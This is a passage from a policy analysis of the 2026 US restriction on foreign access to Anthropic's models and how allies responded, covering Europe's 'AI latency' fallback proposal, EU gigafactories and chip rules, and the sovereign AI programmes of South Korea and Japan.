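The government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, more of its staff's time and a large amount of compute for testing.

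### The reaction of allied governments

Britain spent the first weekend lobbying for an exemption. Washington reportedly answered that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, and several delegations raised a "trusted partners" scheme with Lutnick, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). A European Commission spokesman said that any solution should not discriminate against partners. President Emmanuel Macron warned that France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India asked for broad access, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

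There is little sign that this lobbying restored access to the models. After negotiating with Anthropic, the United States lifted the remaining controls for all countries at once on 30 June, without a scheme for trusted countries. Allied governments had no formal part in the settlement and made no concessions of their own.

France used the moment to promote its own suppliers. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced on 16 June that the civil service would use a tool based on models from the French company Mistral. He also said a French firm would replace the American company Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency, as Bergen and Nussbaum report in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* (2026). Palantir replied that its contract was still in force. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the ban showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models. He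 had already proposed that middle powers share compute and use their companies' places in the supply chain as leverage. In Germany, the economist Clemens Fuest called for more data centres and chip factories. He put Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at under 5 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the United States.

Some of the alarm exaggerated the immediate damage. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few foreign users could have come to depend on it, and they could go back to the model they had used the week before. Yet a British MP, Al Carns, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026). Cyber defenders lost more, because Mythos 5 was much better at their work than the alternatives. Even in their case, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign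 by necessity?*, describe the danger as a future one, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings. They are more worried that, as the order revealed, the producing state can withdraw access in days, without notice and regardless of alliances.

Access also stayed uneven after the order ended, and a foreign government could evidently lose early access without any order from Washington. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models. British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to the Financial Times report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, however, so the shift was not uniform.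 The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks.

### The rules in December 2026

Foreigners no longer need a licence to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Kessler described to Congress the voluntary framework in the June executive order, which lets developers show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and agree with it on trusted partners for early access. No general licensing rule for models appears to have followed. But Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the framework. Foreign customers therefore have no assurance that they will get access to the next model, or keep it.

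The rules on chips are more detailed. A regulation that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The US government fears that buyers in these countries will pass the chips on to China. The regulation also restores older licence requirements for several other groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Those groups include the Gulf states, and the United Arab Emirates has negotiated its own conditions.

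Under a second part of the regulation, a data centre anywhere now needs a licence for its American chips if it rents significant compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This gives the government some control over a remote service by regulating the hardware, a more familiar legal route than the one Lutnick took in June. Operators have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off such customers. The research firm SemiAnalysis has already counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

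| | Diffusion framework, January 2025 | Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Chip rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Chips, and weights of the largest closed models | Use of two running models | Chips, and compute rented to companies from embargoed countries |
| Japan or Germany | Almost free to buy | Barred | No licence for ordinary purchases |
| Poland | Capped | Barred | No licence for ordinary purchases |
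| Singapore | Capped | Barred | Licence needed, unless the buyer is American |
| Status in December 2026 | Dropped | Withdrawn | In force |

Under the exception for American buyers, Microsoft or Amazon can install chips in Singapore without a licence, provided the seller reports the transaction, but a Singaporean company buying the same chips for its own data centre needs a licence. A country trying to hedge can therefore most easily get compute that an American company controls, and the US government could order that company to turn customers away. Thailand is in the same position, although it is a treaty ally of the United States.

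### A failed supplier and a doubtful protector

Countries that hedge against losing access to American AI have seen the United States cut off their access and then reverse the decision. They know the risk is real, though they cannot estimate from a single case how often it will happen. Nuclear hedgers have had less direct evidence, because none has seen its protector's guarantee fail in a war. Park Chung-hee, for example, had to guess from troop withdrawals and the fall of South Vietnam whether the United States would still fight for South Korea.

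In June 2026 the supplier itself caused the loss and no enemy was involved, whereas a protector that fails its ally does harm by leaving it to face an enemy alone. The 1977 dispute over Japan's Tokai plant is a closer parallel, because the United States also used its control over something it had sold. But Japan's ordinary power reactors kept running during that dispute. A reactor usually goes a year or more between refuellings, so even if fuel deliveries stop completely, a government has time to negotiate or find another seller, while it can lose access to a model that runs in an American data centre the same evening.

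The order also mainly affected countries on good terms with Washington, where most of Anthropic's foreign customers were. Some of those customers had joined Project Glasswing less than two weeks before. Anthropic did not offer its models in China or Russia, so their governments had no lawful access to lose. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026) predicts that if AI progress accelerates, restrictions will become more aggressive and allied governments will lobby for a better tier of access than the general public gets.

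The June order would have been a poor test of a national replacement model, because foreign users still had Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and no American ally had a domestic model as good as either. An AI hedge is useful only if the replacement is better than the models the supplier leaves available, so a country that hedges is preparing for a wider or longer cutoff than the one in June.

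Americans lost access to the models too, and within two days more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. If Anthropic and its competitors learn to check nationality reliably, they could obey a similar order without disabling anything for Americans, and the government would then face less pressure at home to restore foreign access.

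## Europe: the proposal for "AI latency"

A month before the June cut-off, Guy Ward-Jackson of the Tony Blair Institute and Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute published a plan for coping with such a cut-off. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (2026), they argue that Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier and should instead aim for AI latency, the ability to replace lost models quickly. They take the idea from nuclear strategy, and their clearest example is Japan.

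### Between self-sufficiency and adoption

The proposal is a compromise between two camps. One wants Europe to own every layer of the technology, from chips and data centres to cloud software and models. Ward-Jackson and McBride cite an estimate that this would cost $300 billion and take a decade. The other camp, in which they place the economist Luis Garicano, wants Europe to import the best models, use them widely and earn its money from applications. Ward-Jackson and McBride accept the second camp's economic reasoning but object that its approach leaves Europe without a fallback.

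The proposal is based on the "surge capacity" of arms factories, which produce little in peacetime but can expand quickly in a war. Europe would keep using American AI models while maintaining the people, machines and practice needed to replace them.

The proposal presents Japan as a country that deliberately kept the ability to build nuclear weapons quickly. Japan's latency was mostly a by-product of energy policy, but that history supports the proposal better than its own account does. Under the proposal, the engineers who keep the fallback ready would do commercial work in normal times. A European fallback would then have paying users to defend it, as Japan's reprocessing programme did.

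Ward-Jackson and McBride do not expect the whole EU to agree, so they propose a coalition of willing states that could include Britain. To join, a country would need a national laboratory, a strong AI company or something equivalent that can adapt open-weight models. They suggest Mistral for France, the Sovereign Tech Agency for Germany, and for Britain either the AI Security Institute or the government's Incubator for AI. These organisations are very unequal: Mistral trains large models, while the German agency funds the upkeep of open-source software and the British institute mainly tests models that others have built.

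The coalition would do five things:

1. Run a flagship programme to adapt leading open-weight models, by fine-tuning them (training them further on chosen data) and by distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs).
2. Invest in shared datasets and compute.
3. Build up people who know every stage of making a model.
4. Buy some open-source systems for government, and practise switching between suppliers.
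5. Agree in advance what counts as a crisis and what happens then.

For the first, they point to Singapore's SEA-LION programme, which adapts American and Chinese open-weight models without trying to match the frontier.

### What Europe has in late 2026

Europe is furthest ahead on adapting models, almost entirely because of Mistral. In October the company released Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that it trained in Europe and that customers can run on their own machines. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that the company is pitching it to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Mistral also calls it the best open-weight model for coding. According to LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026), tests by the firm Artificial Analysis found weaknesses in programming but supported the company's claims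 about cyber defence.

A European fallback can use a model from outside Europe. Mistral announced in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) that its platform would also run GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Europe would depend on China only for later versions of the model.

The weakness is that so much depends on one company, Mistral. It raised €3 billion in September in a round led by Samsung and the Scaleup Europe Fund (ITPro, *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*). Microsoft and Nvidia are also investors (Euronews, 2026). Ward-Jackson and McBride wanted a permanent institution to hold this expertise, but Europe has no public body that does such work on Mistral's scale.

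Compute is a bigger problem. The strongest public machine for AI, the German supercomputer JUPITER, has the power of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Tender Specifications* (2026) by EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing organisation. EuroHPC JU has deployed 12 supercomputers and oversees 19 smaller centres called AI factories. In July it invited companies to bid to build up to seven much larger "gigafactories". The tender requires at least 100,000 chips only at the three large sites, and only in a second phase, although Stan (2026) wrote in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that every gigafactory would house that many.

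| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at first (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 each | 40,000 each |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 each | 100,000 each |
| EU money at first | €100 million each | €200 million each |
| Further EU money, if the next budget allows | up to €400 million each | up to €800 million each |
| Bids due | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

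At these minimum sizes, the seven sites would start with 220,000 H100-equivalents and grow to 600,000. The EU has committed €1 billion so far, which national governments must at least match. Each site will cost €4–5 billion or more. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the public money is a promise to buy compute time once a site is running. Private investors must therefore pay for construction first.

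The timetable has already slipped. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the EU had moved the November deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. Three weeks remained before the original deadline and big consortia tend to file late, so the lack of bids was not very alarming. Nokia, Telia and three other firms announced a joint bid in mid-November (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). By then EuroHPC JU had given bidders for the medium sites until February, because some governments had not finished their budgets. The winners will have about 18 months to start operating, so Europe is unlikely to have a working gigafactory before the second half of 2028.

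Even a finished gigafactory would give governments little surge capacity. The operator would have to make room for an exceptionally heavy government job, such as training a large model, only "on a best-efforts basis". The tender also allows large American cloud companies to be anchor customers, and the services they sell from the site may not be covered by the tender's sovereignty conditions. Open Future objects that these are the companies whose dominance the project should reduce. The more immediate problem for the latency plan is that nobody has reserved the chips for an emergency. A contract clause giving governments priority access to the chips in a declared crisis would make the sites less attractive to investors but would be much cheaper than building a separate reserve.

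The chips will be American. CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, reproduces a Commission announcement of letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them. Those companies cannot promise that the US government will allow the sales. Chips already delivered would keep working after an export ban, so every delay in construction leaves Europe exposed to a ban for longer.

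Mistral may have a large site sooner. It raised $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, according to CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs*. If each chip is equivalent to roughly two and a half H100s, the site would have about 35,000 H100-equivalents, more than JUPITER has. The company plans to have 200 megawatts of capacity by the end of 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030, the Oman Observer reports.

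Shared data is coming slowly. An EU law, for example, will open most health records to researchers and developers across borders, but only from 2029. Europe also educates many good AI researchers, but many of them work for American companies, some in London, Paris or Zurich. They could be valuable in a crisis if European employers could hire them quickly, but nobody has arranged for this.

EU law on switching suppliers is ahead of practice. The Data Act obliges cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor, and from January 2027 they may not charge for the switch. Banks must already keep exit plans for their critical technology suppliers. Hospitals and many public bodies have a more general duty to plan for disruption, which a hospital can meet without ever having tried a second AI model.

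The closest thing to the proposed coalition is the eighteen member states that signed an agreement to buy gigafactory time together. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform lists the signatories, which include France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Poland, but not the Netherlands. Their agreement is about procurement, while the proposal most needs one about emergencies.

### An Article 5 for AI

Ward-Jackson and McBride want the coalition to have an equivalent of Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which NATO members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. They reason that governments that have not settled the threshold beforehand may still be arguing about it while critical services are down.

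Article 5 is less automatic than the comparison suggests. Each ally decides what help to give, and NATO has invoked the article only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also deters attacks largely because the United States backs it. In the AI version, the United States would be the most likely cause of the emergency, and European governments would have to respond to a country that most of them rely on for defence.

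The proposal's example triggers include sudden export restrictions and the loss of remote access to models in critical sectors. The June order would have met the first test and probably failed the second. If any sudden export restriction had been enough, the coalition would have begun a crash programme on 12 June, 18 days before Washington lifted the order. The coalition would have done nothing if the test had been serious disruption to critical sectors, because users could go back to older models. A graded trigger would handle this better. The coalition could switch automatically to a fallback that is already running, which costs little, but should vote before starting to train a new large model, which is expensive.

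The EU's existing law against economic coercion is a poor substitute. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and the member states then have about two more to decide. The law also applies only when a foreign government is trying to force a change of policy, and the June order contained no demands on Europe.

### Leicht's import deals and the $500 billion project

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defended one policy before the June cut-off and a very different one just after it. *Import Imperatives* argued that middle powers have almost no chance of building frontier AI themselves but need it because their competitors and attackers will have it. Leicht therefore advised governments to negotiate national agreements with American developers.

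He matched the safeguards to how badly a supplier might behave. If it only raises prices, a country needs to be able to switch suppliers. If it restricts supply, as oil exporters sometimes do, the country needs providers in several places and some compute at home. He recommended preparing for a complete cut-off with secure domestic systems for national security and a sub-frontier developer, such as Mistral, as a joint fallback for European allies. He warned governments not to shield that developer from competition, because firms would get worse tools and ministers would mistakenly believe they had solved the problem.

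This is close to AI latency, since both plans import the best models and keep second-best ones in reserve, but Leicht considered a complete cut-off unlikely because it would ruin the exporter's credibility. The June order weakened that argument. It also showed that a contract with a developer offers limited protection, because Anthropic had to obey its own government whatever it had promised its customers.

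Days into the cut-off, Leicht (2026) argued in *The Moonshot* that if the best models bring decisive advantages and the United States is unreliable, a country is safe only with a frontier model of its own. He thought no middle power could pay for one alone, and suggested that the EU, Canada and Australia might start a joint company that Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. He estimated the cost at about $500 billion over four years, but stood by only the order of magnitude.

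| Item | Leicht's estimate ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit political opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Public and rented compute until the new sites open | 25 |
| Energy and electricity grids | 13 |
| Access to foreign coding agents | 3 |
| Sum | 486–511 |

The project would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each does the work of at least two H100s, so the project would have at least ten times the minimum computing power planned for all seven gigafactories after expansion. The US government could refuse to export the chips. Leicht proposes that the coalition counter this by threatening to withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that American industry needs, which he admits is very risky. In an interview on 19 June, he told Reed (2026) that no treasury would currently agree to pay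 its share, and that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost. By that estimate, the project would now cost close to $600 billion.

*The Moonshot* also contains the most serious objection to AI latency. Leicht argues that AI latency is a poor use of money whether or not the United States restricts access to the models that decide economic and military competition. If it does, a country with a second-best model is still at its mercy. If it doesn't, the country would do better to buy the American models. Followers may also fall further behind under restrictions, because they cannot copy frontier models they can no longer observe.

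Leicht's objection holds if the restriction is permanent and only the best model matters. Governments have to plan without knowing what kind of restriction they will face, and June's was short and covered two models. A fallback's yearly value is roughly *p* × *d* × *s*, where *p* is the yearly chance of a cut-off, *d* its length in days, and *s* the loss the fallback prevents per day. With invented figures of a 10 per cent chance, 60 days and €50 million per day, the fallback would be worth €300 million a year. Leicht is in effect arguing that *s* is close to zero when it matters. That may be right for a contest between armies, but it is wrong for most office work.

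His point about coding agents, the AI systems that write and test software, is harder to answer. They already do much of the work inside American laboratories, and the best ones are American. A coalition that lost access to American models would lose its engineers' best tools just as it asked them to build a replacement. Installing an existing open-weight model takes far less engineering than training a new one. Europe should therefore have a fallback running before a crisis, so that it has to build as little as possible once one starts.

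### Caffarra and the adoption-first writers

In a later essay, Leicht returns to interdependence and urges European manufacturers to combine their industrial data and expertise with American models. Cristina Caffarra (2026), a competition economist, attacks this plan in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*. Caffarra asks who will control the system once a factory and a model are integrated, and who will keep the profits. Caffarra argues that a contract cannot settle this because the supplier's power grows after the deal is signed. Europe has already lost such a contest in cloud computing, and Caffarra concludes that it must build its own technology or lose again.

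A European stack would still run on American chips for years and would not help if a cut-off came before it was finished. European manufacturers would also lose business if foreign competitors used better models in the meantime. But Caffarra's warning about lock-in points to a gap in the latency proposal. Ward-Jackson and McBride would have governments practise changing suppliers, yet most AI use is in companies. A carmaker that has built its production line around one American model could find switching slow and expensive, even with a good public fallback.

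Adoption-first writers worry more that Europe uses AI too little. Only about 13.5 per cent of EU companies with ten or more staff used AI in 2024, though the share rose to 20 per cent in 2025. They argue that using AI too little does certain harm every year, whereas a cut-off may never come, and that engineers who maintain a spare model are not helping hospitals and factories use the one they have. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of this case and advises most countries to concentrate on access and wide use.

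But wide use also makes a cut-off more damaging, as Song and colleagues accept. They say countries need some domestic compute for critical work such as health care and national security, and a fallback in case outside access fails. Ward-Jackson contributed to their paper, and the two positions differ mostly in emphasis. An adoption-first government could support the cheaper parts of the latency plan, such as switching drills and a few local servers, without giving up much.

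### An imagined cut-off in March 2027

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 Washington bars foreigners from every American model, old and new, and stops chip exports to Europe, which is much harsher than the June order. Suppose also that a hospital group serving two million people and a national cyber-defence agency both use American models heavily.

The hospital group drafts letters, summarises records and translates with AI. Say it processes 100,000 documents a day at 6,000 tokens (word fragments) each, or 600 million tokens. Its fallback is Mistral Medium 3.5, an open-weight model with 128 billion parameters that can run on only four chips, according to heise online's *Mistral AI*. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 2.6 × 10^11. If the work is spread over ten hours and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the group needs:

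(600,000,000 × 2.6 × 10^11) ÷ (36,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 11 chips

Demand comes in peaks, and chips generate text less efficiently than this assumes, so 30 chips would be safer. They would cost very roughly €1 million. At the same rate, all the hospitals in the EU would need about 7,000 chips, less than a third of JUPITER's capacity. If hospitals used agents that work through long tasks on their own, they could need many times more.

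In week 1, groups that have installed and tested the fallback switch their software to it and lose some quality, while the others go back to typing, which is slow but rarely dangerous. Some groups discover that their preparation was incomplete. The Decoder reports that customers can run Mistral's models fully offline through Microsoft's Azure Local, but a hospital that does so still relies on an American company for updates and support.

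The cyber agency has more trouble replacing its American model. Mistral Large 4 is the obvious substitute, and anyone can download it. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about a terabyte. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so the agency needs a bigger cluster than many public bodies own. Even with enough hardware, its analysts will probably find fewer flaws than they did with the American model.

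In week 2, everyone who did not prepare wants the same chips, and no new hardware is arriving. Mistral sells guaranteed capacity to companies that sign multi-year commitments, so it serves those companies first. A health ministry could ask for time on the JUPITER supercomputer, but it is set up for researchers' projects, and adapting it to answer thousands of clinicians at once would take weeks. Hospitals are competing with banks for capacity because governments did not agree on emergency priorities beforehand.

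In weeks 3 and 4, the hospital's remaining problem is legal. Software that helps diagnose patients counts as a medical device in the EU, and replacing the model inside it can require a new certificate, which often takes a year or more. Letters and summaries are back to normal, but a diagnostic tool built on an American model stays off unless its maker certified a second model in advance. Ministers also have to decide whether to start training a large new model. They remember that the last cut-off ended after 18 days, and without an agreed trigger they are likely to wait.

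**Weeks 5 to 12.** Engineers fine-tune the hospital's model on local letters, which helps most in smaller languages such as Estonian, and by May few staff think about the change. The agency's position gets worse because American models keep improving, and criminals and foreign intelligence services will get some of them through stolen accounts. American software companies will use the same models to repair their products, which also protects European customers. The agency therefore worries most about software that only Europeans maintain, such as the control systems of a national power grid, where it has to find the flaws itself with a model from the previous autumn.

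## South Korea, Japan and the UAE: national AI programmes below the frontier

South Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are each spending billions of dollars on sovereign AI, and all three depend on American chips. They would retain very different capabilities if the United States cut them off. South Korean companies can already train and run large models on machines they control. Japan is paying for more of this capacity, which is due by 2028. The UAE has some capable model developers, but American companies run much of its computing.

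### Moving dependence to another layer

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. The index listed 139 projects when it came out in April 2026, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter by one of the index's creators. The August update, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, lists 184.

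In April about 70 per cent of the projects had a foreign partner. By August the share was 63 per cent, and about four-fifths of those, or roughly half of all the projects, had an American partner. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects.

The count covers only partners that a project discloses, so it probably understates the dependence. The index lists only South Korean partners for A.X K1, a model from the South Korean telecoms company SK Telecom, but the company trained it on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips.

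CNAS argues that a national data centre only shifts dependence on American technology from one layer to another. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) makes a similar point about the projects Washington supports abroad, in which the chips, the leading models and the cloud systems stay under American control wherever the data centre is. Consensus Drift's *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI* observes that many governments want to hedge against American technology, but Washington is offering them more of it as a way to do so.

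This is correct but incomplete. The layer the dependence moves to matters a great deal, because cut-offs at some layers take effect much faster than at others.

| What the state depends on | What happens if the supplier stops |
|---|---|
| A model running in an American data centre | Access ends the same day |
| An American company running a data centre on the state's own soil | Services can end the same day, although the chips stay in the country |
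| A downloaded open-weight model | The copy keeps working, but no newer version comes |
| Imported chips | Installed chips keep working, but the state cannot add to them or replace them |

A state that replaces a remote model with imported chips therefore gains time. If a hypothetical 5 per cent of its chips failed each year, 86 per cent would still work three years after an export ban. They would be slower than newer chips, but ministries and hospitals could go on using them. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly think that middle powers can realistically run and govern models at home, but cannot train new ones at the leaders' pace.

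### South Korea: a contest to build a national model

South Korea's science ministry started a contest in June 2025 to build a national foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other organisations can adapt). The target was at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The ministry chose five teams. It gives them chips and drops the weakest after each round. According to Digital Today, the purpose is to end the country's technological, cultural and economic-security dependence on foreign models and make South Korea one of the top three AI powers.

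| Team | First round, January 2026 | Second round, August 2026 | Index score, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | Through, with the top score | Through | 31 |
| SK Telecom | Through | Through | 35 |
| Upstage | Through | Through | 37 |
| Motif Technologies | Not yet in the contest | Out | 47 |
| Naver Cloud | Out | – | – |
| NC AI | Out | – | – |

The scores in the last column come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability. Motif's model ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, as Lee reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). The ministry still eliminated Motif and kept LG, which had the lowest score of the four.

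The scoring that eliminated Motif gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert reviews and 25 for user ratings. Only 4 points separated the best and worst teams on the benchmarks, and the ministry said Motif's model was less usable than the others. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*), but in October the other three teams were still the only ones left.

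Teams were also suspected of tuning their models to the tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, and the firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation, according to 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

The ministry's preference for usability is easier to defend if the aim is a fallback, which has to work in ordinary offices at short notice. SK Telecom already serves its model to large numbers of customers, and Upstage has worked with FuriosaAI, a South Korean chip designer. The ministry could also still use Motif's model in a crisis, despite having dropped the company, because the model is open-source. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the best open-source model from outside China.

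These models are nonetheless small efforts by American standards. A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for each token, and SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the total was about:

6 × (3.3 × 10^10) × 10^13 ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

That is a fiftieth of the 10^26 operations above which the 2025 diffusion framework treated closed models as sensitive. It is still serious engineering. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of government-commissioned national models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters.

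### What counts as built from scratch

Naver Cloud was eliminated in January because its model used a vision encoder with trained weights taken from Qwen, the open-weight model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. A vision encoder turns images into numbers that a language model can process. The ministry allows open-source tools, but a team must train its own weights from scratch, and no outsider may hold licensing rights that restrict the result, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

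Digital Today quotes professors on both sides. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University supported the decision, arguing that a model meant for critical infrastructure should not carry a risk of technological dependence. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University thought the ministry should instead test whether the country has the right to modify and run the model independently, wherever its parts came from.

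Lee Kyung-jeon has the better argument on the narrow question of a cut-off, since Alibaba cannot recall weights that Naver has already downloaded under an open licence. The stricter rule makes more sense as a test of skill. AI latency includes the ability to build the next model, and a team that borrows a component has not shown that it could make one. A borrowed component could also have hidden flaws.

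The rule is oddly selective, though. It excluded a team for using a Chinese component that nobody could withdraw, even though the government supplied the contestants with American chips that Washington could stop selling.

### South Korea's chips and its second project

Nvidia promised South Korea 260,000 chips in October 2025. Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai Motor and the government are each due to get 50,000, and Naver Cloud 60,000, so companies will own about four-fifths of them. By mid-November 2026 the government had the equivalent of about 21,000 Nvidia B200s and expected the rest of its share by early 2027, according to *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit* (Nam, 2026).

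CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026) reports that 10,000 of the South Korean state's chips had arrived and were in use. 최's *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (2026) reports that in June the government chose three South Korean companies, Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice, to buy and run 10,000 more at a cost of about 2 trillion won ($1.5 billion). Washington could not shut these machines down by ordering an American operator to do so.

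Delivery of the remaining chips is less certain. Jensen Huang, who had promised them to South Korea during a visit, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. Elon Musk wrote that many of Huang's deals were handshake agreements that might not survive his departure. The ministry met Nvidia the next day and said the company had reconfirmed the whole order. Musk had no part in the South Korean deal, so his remark is weak evidence about it, but a hedge that depends on one company's goodwill can fail even if no government decides to end it.

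In 1975, American pressure kept South Korea from receiving the French reprocessing plant it had ordered, which showed that a hedger is most exposed between ordering equipment and receiving it. South Korea has more bargaining power in AI because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia's chips need. A complete break with the United States would therefore hurt both sides.

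South Korean firms design AI chips too, but these may not give the country much independence. On 9 November Nvidia, SK Telecom and the start-up Rebellions signed a memorandum to link Rebellions' chips with Nvidia's in the same data centres, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, SKT, Rebellions to jointly establish heterogeneous computing system for AI* (2026). The link uses Nvidia's own technology, NVLink Fusion. The arrangement should help Rebellions find customers, but its chips will depend on American technology to work in these systems.

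Naver's data centre in Sejong mixes national and foreign interests in another way. NAVER (2026) announced that it would work with Nvidia and the Canadian investor Brookfield to expand the site's planned "sovereign AI factory" from 55 to 200 megawatts. It said the site would serve AI developers based in the United States as well as South Korea. In a cut-off, the government would have to decide quickly whether the foreign customers keep their share of the chips.

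South Korea's government now doubts that the contest can produce what it wants. Officials say Claude Mythos Preview changed the competition. They therefore plan a separate project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state investment, which private companies must match. The state plans to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*.

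South Korea aims to build a model that can compete with the best Chinese open-weight models. One reason to spend billions on matching models that anyone can already download is that future ones may not be free. Kan and colleagues point out that open licences are becoming more restrictive. For example, Moonshot, the Chinese maker of Kimi K3, requires companies that earn over $20 million a year from selling access to models to negotiate a separate agreement. Another reason is that training a model keeps together a team that could build its successor.

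The project may still fall short on cybersecurity, which is part of the reason the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wants it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test in which Kimi K3 broke all the way through a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. A South Korean model equal to Kimi K3 would be useful to the country's cyber defenders, but much weaker than the models its allies and some of its attackers might have.

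*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the original contest will continue alongside the new project, with two winners due in February 2027 and the new project starting in March. Bae says the contest's models will serve industry and public offices. Lee Seong-yeop, who had backed the from-scratch rule, expects those users to switch to the frontier project's model if it succeeds, and wonders why the state should pay for both. The clear advantage of the cheaper track as insurance is that its models already exist.

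### Japan: a national model for factories

Japan is putting most of its new AI funding into one company, Noetra, which started work on 16 July 2026 with 44 Japanese firms as shareholders, including SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. The state will contribute up to 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) over five years. It has set aside 387.3 billion yen for the first year, and the rest depends on progress, according to Chen (2026) in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*.

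Noetra is developing a multimodal model, one that handles images and sound as well as text, and plans to use 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, as Hsiao reports in *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project* (2026). The chips will go to Sakai, near Osaka, by 2028. The company expects to show a first model by March 2027 and hopes a later version can guide robots, factories and vehicles by 2030, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026).

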